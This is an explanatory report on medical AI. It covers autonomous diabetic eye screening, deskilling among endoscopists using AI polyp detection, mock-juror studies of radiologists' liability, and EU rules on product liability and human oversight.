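*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) points out that makers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or ask the hospital to cover harm caused by its own staff. A clinic therefore has to read its contract as well as the maker's public promise. Abràmoff, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues expect real clarity only once courts have decided cases. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the maker's promise "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". Works in Progress reports that malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone.

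### What the clinic still has to do

The clinic first has to choose suitable patients. The FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The trial in young people enrolled patients below that age. Someone with symptoms such as sudden blurred vision needs a doctor, whatever the software reports.

Taking usable photographs can be difficult. In the pivotal trial, only 65% of patients had a usable set on the first attempt, and 24% needed eye drops, which can take half an hour to work. Once the images are good enough, the operator seems to matter little. When three operators with two cameras repeatedly photographed 24 people, the AI's results agreed 99.6% of the time.

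The clinic must then refer patients with a positive result, retest or refer those with no result, and tell those with a negative result to return. It should also explain that the test doesn't cover glaucoma. Nobody at the clinic can tell from a negative result that the software has started to miss more disease, so outside monitoring is as necessary as it is with chest X-rays.

### Why doctors accepted this division of work

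The software is used to answer one question about one disease, on a scale that specialists had long agreed on. Radiologists have no comparable agreement on what counts as a normal chest X-ray. Errors are also easier to correct than in most of radiology. A false alarm leads to an eye exam that the patient should have had anyway, and there is usually still time for another test after a missed case.

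The strongest argument for screening without a specialist is that many patients would otherwise have no exam. Suppose 190 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, close to the rate among the pivotal trial's ordinary recruits. If 40% of them see a specialist who misses nothing, she finds 76 cases. Suppose instead that a primary-care clinic photographs 90% of the 1,000 and the AI is as accurate as it was in the trial. It flags 149 people with the disease and about 68 without it.

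| Share of flagged patients who see a specialist | People with retinopathy who reach a specialist |
|---|---|
| 36% | 54 |
| 51% | 76 |
| 64% | 95 |

A less accurate test can therefore get more people treated, but in this example only if more than about half of the people it flags go on to see a specialist, assuming that nobody else does. The threshold is much lower where hardly anyone sees a specialist to begin with, as in much of Africa.

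Specialists also had less to lose than radiologists do when AI clears X-rays. In the example, they would see at most 217 people instead of 400, and about two-thirds of them, rather than one-fifth, would have retinopathy. Specialists would still confirm the diagnosis and treat the patient. Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, had complained that routine exams were filling specialists' schedules. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, the specialists' professional body, is leading trials of the software in community health centres.

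The argument is weaker where most patients are already screened, as in England. The national programme there began in 2003 and screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, 82.7% of those invited, using human graders, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. AI could reduce the graders' work but would give few more patients access to screening. Researchers working with the National Health Service tested eight AI systems on more than 200,000 past screening visits. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy* reports that one of them, made by Remidio, detected 87% of referable disease and about 97% of the most advanced form, and could cut human grading by up to 80%.

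### Payment and slow adoption

US clinics bill insurers with a code for each service, and the older codes for remote eye photographs were written for images read by a person. In January 2021 a separate code, 92229, took effect for retinal images that AI interprets alone. AEYE Health, which sells a competing system, puts the average payment in 2025 at about $45 to $55, compared with $17 to $18 for remote reading. The AI exam also counts towards a quality measure on which US health plans compete, so insurers have a reason to encourage it.

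Payment didn't bring rapid adoption. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of records from nearly five million US patients with diabetes, of whom only 0.09% had an AI exam under the new billing code. Use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023, while use of older forms of remote imaging nearly tripled. The records come from 62 healthcare organisations and leave out exams billed in other ways, so they may understate use. Almost half of the patients who had AI imaging were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of imaging, which suggests that the software was reaching some of the people with the poorest access to eye care.

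More recent figures are patchy. By 2026 the maker was reporting more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, but that doesn't show how many patients they test. In *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (Steinzor and Armstrong, 2026), Armstrong, an ophthalmologist, says that many tools are expensive and that understaffed clinics lack time to take the photographs. A clinic that tests 250 patients a year at $50 each takes in only $12,500, which has to cover the camera, the software and staff time. Early payments were even lower, because Medicare's regional contractors set rates that the ophthalmologists' academy considered inadequate, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*. Canada has no billing rate for AI screening, AJMC (2026) reports.

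Newer systems are designed to make the photography cheaper and quicker. Digital Diagnostics has tested LumineticsGo, a version that needs one image per eye from a handheld camera (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that its system gave a result for 245 of 256 patients in a busy Israeli clinic, without eye drops and with an operator who had only an hour's training. The third system with FDA clearance, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% in its own trial. These figures can't show whether it is better than IDx-DR, because the two trials tested different patients. Buyers can learn more from comparisons on identical images, and ICEH's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) includes one of four other commercial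 systems.

Patients who screen positive still need someone to treat them. Head Topics' *New Hampshire FQHC Deploys AI for Diabetes Eye Screening* reports that a community health centre in rural New Hampshire has begun using LumineticsCore in a two-year pilot led by the ophthalmologists' academy. Staff help patients with a positive result book a visit with a volunteer ophthalmologist, and eligible patients pay nothing out of pocket. The pilot runs until December 2028 and aims to screen at least half of the centre's diabetic patients who are due for an eye exam.

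## Colonoscopy and the skills of doctors who work with AI

Colonoscopy specialists have a skill they could lose by working with AI, unlike the clinic staff who photograph eyes for diabetic screening, who never learned to read a retina. A specialist still carries out every colonoscopy, and AI helps her look for polyps, small growths on the lining of the large bowel. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that experienced doctors found fewer polyps when working without AI than they had before they started using it on other patients. If using AI caused the decline, it could weaken the skill doctors need to notice AI's mistakes.

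### What AI adds during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws it. She is mainly looking for adenomas, benign polyps that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, sometimes with a sound. She decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so it will miss a polyp behind a fold if she doesn't look there.

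The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is her adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. The rate doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many adenomas she missed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) cite research in which doctors examined the same patients twice in a row and the first examination missed about 26% of adenomas. They also cite evidence that each extra percentage point in the detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between colonoscopies. But the rate also depends on who the patients are, and a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts as much as one that finds five large ones.

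AI clearly raises this rate while it is in use. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three products with the best evidence raised the rate by a relative 15 to 26%, so a doctor with a rate of 25% would reach between 29 and 32%.

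Altal and colleagues published the newest meta-analysis, which covers trainees and less experienced doctors, in October 2026. In five trials with 3,158 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 17%, so doctors found adenomas in one more patient for every 15 colonoscopies. Results varied enough that a similar new trial could plausibly show anything from a 5% fall to a 46% rise. AI made no detectable difference to how often doctors found advanced adenomas, which are large or look more dangerous under the microscope, but the trials included too few of these to rule out a benefit.

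In the 13 trials pooled in *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026), nearly all the extra polyps found with AI measured 5 mm or less. Doctors using AI remove roughly 11 to 39% more polyps that could never have become cancer, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths. The 3% figure comes from comparing doctors with different detection rates, so it may not apply to a percentage point gained by using AI to find tiny polyps.

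### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some dates and not others, so the team could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

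| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI.

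The missing adenomas were probably mostly small ones. Doctors found advanced adenomas about equally often in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

### Other explanations for the fall

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or they may have done the same amount of work on different patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times, which would have helped show whether the doctors were hurrying.

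The patients also differed after AI was introduced. More of them were men, which should have raised the rate because men tend to have more adenomas. But they were also slightly younger, and people under 60 have far fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could have missed a lower risk among patients from the waiting list.

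The results with AI switched on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. The Polish centres used ENDO-AID, the product that raised detection by 26% in Shinozaki and colleagues' analysis. If the patients were comparable and the doctors had only become dependent on the AI, the rate with AI should have been above the original 28.4%, perhaps as high as 36%, but it was 25.3%. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were low. So would doctors becoming less thorough at exposing the bowel lining, because the AI can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen.

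Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who use it on some patients may do worse on the control patients, whom they examine without it. In the later months of the Polish data, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate was 28.4% before doctors had AI. This is a serious possibility, but it depends on AI having caused the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

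About two-thirds of the fall in detections came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. Unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own, and the study included no centre without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

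### Later studies with and without AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
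|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on, but after adjusting for which of them did the colonoscopies in each phase, their final rate was about the same as their initial rate. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting change.

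This doesn't refute the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. A doctor who expects help most of the time might search less carefully on days without it, then recover once the help is permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary in this way. They also left out polyps under 5 mm, where most of the fall in detection in the Polish study may have occurred.

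A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a Japanese hospital is closer to the Polish arrangement, because only half of the examination rooms had AI. According to the October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. But ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill, and the team included developers of the AI. According to the editorial, the fall in detection in the Polish study was also greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

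So far, one result is worrying and two are reassuring, but none comes from a study that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. The fall in detection in Poland was probably real, but the evidence that AI caused it is weak, and the evidence that anyone permanently lost a skill is even weaker.

### Skills that trainees may never acquire

A trainee who works with AI might never develop the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this "never-skilling". If the AI always points out the suspicious spot, the trainee gets less practice at searching for it herself and learning from her mistakes. She might also pick up a bad habit from the AI, such as dismissing a kind of faint nodule that it tends to miss. More practice without AI could help a trainee who never learned to search, but it might only reinforce a bad habit unless somebody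 corrects her.

Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's unaided work before and after she uses AI. To detect never-skilling, they have to compare the unaided work of trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it. None of the five trials that Altal and colleagues pooled made this comparison, because they measured detection only while the AI was on. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined later independent work and reported better results after training with AI, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

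The best experimental evidence comes from lung scans. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. After a one-hour lecture, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, with or without an AI's output. They then judged whether nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous. The correct answers had been established by surgery or three years of follow-up. The AI alone was right on 83% of the scans.

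In the first experiment, students who had AI only in the workshop later scored 71% without it, compared with 68% for students who never had it. In the second, some students had AI for the first 15 test scans but not for the last 15. They got 88% of those last scans right, while students who had never had AI got 78%. The students who used AI had apparently learned something from it that they could apply without it.

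In the first experiment, the students who trained with AI but worked without it raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity fell by about five percentage points. They may have learned to be too reluctant to call a nodule cancer. However, the fall was at the edge of statistical significance, and in the second experiment sensitivity rose by about four points after training with a simpler AI display.

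These results show that beginners can learn from AI over a short course, but not what happens to trainees who use it every day for five years. By then, the easy early lessons are over and trainees have less reason to think through each case before looking at the AI's answer.

### Whether AI makes different readers' errors more alike

If doctors all learn from the same AI, each could become more accurate, but a second opinion could become less useful because two doctors would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

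He and colleagues tested this by simulating committees of three students. If the first two disagreed, the third decided, which gives the same result as a majority vote. If each student is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the committee is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.71, for example, the committee should be right 80% of the time. The real figure was 73%, because the students tended to get the same scans wrong.

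| When students had AI | One student | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Test only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Workshop and test | 81% | 89% | 91% |
| Second experiment: never | 78% | 82% | 87% |
| Workshop only | 82% | 86% | 92% |
| First half of test only | 88% | 93% | 96% |

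(The figures for the second experiment cover the last 15 scans, which all students read without AI.)

Training with AI made errors slightly more alike. In the first experiment, committees trained with AI fell seven points short of the accuracy expected if their members' errors were independent, compared with six points for committees without AI training. In the second, the shortfalls were six and five points. The overlap in errors reduced the benefit of AI training, but the committees trained with AI were still more accurate.

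Using AI during the test had the opposite effect, which is surprising because everyone saw the same output. A likely explanation is that beginners make many of the same mistakes on their own, and the AI corrected a lot of them. The students also rejected about two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers, so they didn't all copy its errors. If they had, three opinions would have been no more useful than one on those scans. Doctors who defer to AI more than these students did could get the opposite result from theirs.

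### Keeping enough skill to catch the AI's errors

Wu argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task to AI unless they understand it well enough to recognise the AI's mistakes. Routine reliance could erode that ability, and a department might not notice until the AI failed or a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

Colonoscopy is also harder to audit than a chest X-ray. A steward can re-read a stored X-ray, but a recording of a colonoscopy can't show a part of the bowel that the doctor never exposed. She could track each doctor's detection rate on days without AI, but each doctor does too few colonoscopies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, she would need about 820 colonoscopies from before AI arrived and 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before it arrived, so she could monitor a large department but not an individual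 doctor.

Researchers and teachers have proposed several ways to preserve skill:

- **Reading first without AI.** Wu wants trainees to interpret a scan before they see the AI's answer. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists looked at the images before switching on the AI's marks, but the team didn't test whether this preserved their unaided skill. The method is awkward in colonoscopy because the box appears while the doctor is searching. Altal and colleagues suggest that a trainee could instead judge what kind of polyp she has found before software gives its opinion.
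- **Sessions with the AI off.** The Polish doctors already did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. If AI did cause their fall in detection, regular sessions without it weren't enough to prevent it. Such sessions still show how well doctors work unaided, but patients examined in them lose whatever benefit the AI offers.
- **Simulated cases with planted errors.** Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, proposes giving students cases in which the AI is deliberately set up wrongly and grading them on whether they notice and correct it. Simulators have improved doctors' technical skills in real endoscopies, according to a review that Altal and colleagues cite, but Hayes acknowledges that the effect on uncritical acceptance of AI still needs direct testing.

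Altal and colleagues propose the trial that would help most. It would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then measure both groups' detection without it. Until someone runs that trial, there is no good evidence that any of these remedies preserves skill.

Hospitals could also give AI only to the doctors who benefit from it. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no detectable benefit. In a trial with 1,356 participants in Taiwan, AI significantly raised detection only in one exploratory subgroup, mostly by finding tiny adenomas (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). Pedersen and colleagues would therefore give priority to trainees and doctors early in their careers. But trainees also most need to learn to search for themselves, so this policy makes the trial proposed by Altal and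 colleagues more urgent. It is also not certain that experts gain little, since Shinozaki and colleagues found similar benefits when they included only trials with experienced doctors.

### Skills that doctors might safely give up

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Wu points out that CT and MRI made some of the skills for interpreting ordinary X-rays less important, and that nobody expects pilots to calculate every aspect of a flight by hand. If AI reliably finds 3 mm polyps, an endoscopist might do better to focus on examining the bowel thoroughly and deciding which polyps to remove. Even if AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, patients may have lost little, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

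This argument works only if the AI is always available and somebody else can detect its failures. Not all hospitals have AI, and Wu wants radiologists to be able to work safely without it. A primary-care clinic whose staff can't read a retina can use eye-screening software because specialists elsewhere can check the software against expert readings. Similarly, a hospital could let most of its doctors lose some skill at spotting small polyps if a few kept that skill and regularly tested the AI.

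An endoscopist who uses AI still has to steer the camera, clean the lining and look behind the folds, and better polyp-detection software can't make up for doing this badly. A hospital that relies on AI to find polyps therefore has more reason to measure how thoroughly its doctors expose the bowel, which the adenoma detection rate reflects only indirectly.

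## Mock malpractice trials and the law on who answers for an error

A doctor who can recognise an AI's mistakes must also be willing to overrule it. If she overrules it and is wrong, the patient may sue her, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that the AI's correct answer would count heavily against her. The law can shift some of the liability to the software's maker or the hospital, but how much depends on the country and, in the European Union, on rules that are only now starting to apply.

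### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

In June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* with more than 1,300 lay participants. The participants read about patients who were suing a radiologist for missing something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after treatment came late. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI had examined the scan too, and had either found the abnormality or missed it. Some of these also learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

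| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

When the AI had found the bleed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was more than 15 points higher than with no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the share was only six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So unless jurors hear about error rates, using AI exposes a radiologist who misses something to a large legal risk and gives her little protection.

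The error rate in the third row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

The verdict may depend heavily on which error rate the jury hears. Where disease is rare, a radiologist who rejected a correct alarm could point out that most of the AI's alarms are wrong. The patient's lawyer could reply that the same AI finds nine cancers in ten. Both statements can be accurate, but the first is more relevant, because the radiologist had to judge an alarm without knowing whether the patient had cancer.

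Juries also see a biased sample of overrides. At Northwell Health, specialists sided with the radiologist on roughly 150 of the 180 lung-clot alarms that radiologists had rejected. A patient could sue over one of the other 30, but would have no reason to sue over a false alarm that the radiologist correctly rejected.

### Reading the scan before and after the AI's result

In a March 2026 paper in *Nature Health*, the same group tested whether the order of work matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient left with irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged the bleed. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of the jurors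 found that she had failed in her duty of care in the first version, and 53% in the second.

If the groups were equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be fairly modest. The figure for reading the scan once is close to the first experiment's figure for an AI that found the bleed, and the figure for reading it twice is close to that experiment's figure for no AI. Reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct AI, though the two experiments had different participants.

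The experiment can't show why the jurors were more lenient. The second radiologist formed an opinion before the AI could influence her, but she also read the scan twice. If jurors only care about the second reading, reading the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would protect her just as well. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would help her if the AI had missed the bleed too.

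### The incentive to follow the AI

In the Penn State release, Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, described the pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If a radiologist responds by ordering more tests, the patient goes through the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the cost.

A radiologist's interests can diverge from her patient's. Suppose that missing a bleed is 20 times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Follow-up is then worthwhile if the chance of a bleed is above one in 21, so a radiologist who puts the chance at one in 50 on a flagged scan should reject the flag. But if she rejects 50 such flags, she will probably miss about one bleed, and that patient could sue her. If she orders 50 follow-up scans instead, about 49 patients will have one they didn't need, and probably none of them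 will sue.

In breast screening, this kind of caution could undo part of what the Swedish trial achieved, because its radiologists kept false alarms from rising by rejecting most of the AI's strongest warnings.

Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, and some radiologists now protect themselves by explaining in their reports why they disagree with the AI, according to *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026). Parikh and Lexa see this as low-value work that slows radiologists down and breeds resentment. The notes could also help a department learn where its AI fails, but only if radiologists write them candidly, and they may be less candid if they expect a lawyer to read the notes.

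A hospital might also choose a workflow based on how it would look in court. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that having radiologists read each scan twice would take more time but reduce their liability when they miss something. It may not make diagnoses more accurate, though, since radiologists who read chest X-rays this way didn't detectably improve. The second reading could also take up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

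### What mock verdicts can't show

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors deliberate together after hearing witnesses for both sides, who might explain why the bleed was hard to see or why the AI's alarms are often wrong. Lawyers settle most malpractice claims before a jury decides them, although the verdict they expect affects the settlement amount.

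Deliberation could weaken the effect of AI, but group decisions could also magnify it. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like Bernstein's participants. If 56% of them side with the patient, at least seven of the 12 jurors will start out on her side about 56% of the time. If nearly 75% do, that happens more than 90% of the time. A shift of less than 20 percentage points among individuals can turn a close case into one the radiologist would be unwise to take to trial. These percentages aren't predictions of verdicts, because many courts require more than a bare majority.

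In Germany, judges rather than lay people decide malpractice cases, and they usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor either accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

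| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the second row combines two possible faults. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment is clearer. Among US adults, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's recommendation raised the score by about 0.4 points in both cases, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3. When the AI recommends a non-standard dose, a doctor who accepts the advice gets only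 the first benefit and one who rejects it gets only the second, so the two scored about the same.

German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also gave lower ratings to a doctor who rejected standard advice. Replacing the jury with a medical expert may therefore not remove the pressure to follow AI. But even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so these participants leaned towards calling every decision reasonable. The experiment also concerned a choice of treatment rather than the reading of a scan.

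The US results agree with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults. The experiments suggest that the greater danger may be that the law discourages doctors from rejecting conventional AI advice. Some legal scholars had instead warned that it would discourage them from following unusual advice. Real verdicts would be better evidence, but Tacconelli and colleagues write that there are still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

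### Negligence, defective products and the hospital's duty

In both the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. Missing a detectable cancer isn't in itself negligent, because competent radiologists miss some too.

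AI could change what counts as competent care. If a tool marks a suspicious area, a court may well expect the radiologist to look at it again before rejecting it. If most radiologists use AI for a task, a patient might argue that a radiologist who worked without it was careless. And a radiologist who follows an incorrect AI result may not be able to defend herself by blaming the tool, especially if the error was obvious from the image.

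A claim against the software's maker can instead rest on product liability. Where this liability is strict, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. But it can be hard to say what counts as a defect in software known to make some errors. It can also be hard to prove what caused an error, because nobody can easily trace how a neural network reached its answer, as the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out.

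A hospital often has to pay for its employees' negligence. It may also be negligent itself, for example if it buys an unsuitable tool, doesn't test it locally, doesn't train staff to use it or ignores signs that the software has got worse. This second kind of claim matters most when the AI reports scans alone, because there may be no radiologist to sue.

Such a claim can still fail on causation. Suppose a hospital stops re-reading a sample of the chest X-rays that its AI clears, and the AI then misses a patient's lung cancer. The hospital was careless, but the sample would probably not have included her X-ray. She would have to show that the checks would have revealed a wider problem in time for the hospital to fix it or switch the AI off. Even a diligent hospital might not have noticed the problem from a monthly sample of only a few hundred X-rays.

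### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly covers software. As corrected in May, it applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new law doesn't yet cover most AI now in hospitals. A substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

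Each member state has until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Jones Day reports that only Hungary had done so by June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft, though its government still expected to meet the deadline.

The directive makes it easier for a patient to prove her case against a maker:

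1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
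4. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a mammography AI misses a cancer but finds 90% of cancers overall, as its instructions stated. The maker can argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. The patient can reply that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give a stated error rate. The patient may still have the weaker case, even if a newer version would have found her cancer, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

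The maker owes the patient the same amount even if a radiologist also missed the cancer. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that. A contract between the maker and the hospital can't limit what the patient can claim from the maker, so any liability cap they negotiate only affects how the two of them split the loss.

A hospital can count as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which could cover a hospital that builds its own AI for drafting reports. It could also cover a hospital that substantially modifies a commercial product outside the maker's control. Moving the AI's threshold within the range the maker allows probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but moving it beyond that range might. A steward who wants the AI to clear more X-rays would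 be wise to get the maker's agreement first.

The directive doesn't govern negligence claims against doctors and hospitals, which remain under national law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have addressed gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud (2026) in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. The Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products in the UK too. Its consultation runs until January 2027 and its final report is due late in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

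### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most diagnostic AI falls into this group because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, hospitals must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

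These duties don't apply to medical AI yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline confirmed that date in October. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also limits the duties' reach in two ways. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties it will relax where device law already gives equal protection, and these could include human oversight. Systems in use before August 2028 will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate provisions apply to systems meant for public authorities. A proposed revision of device law could further reduce the Act's role in medicine.

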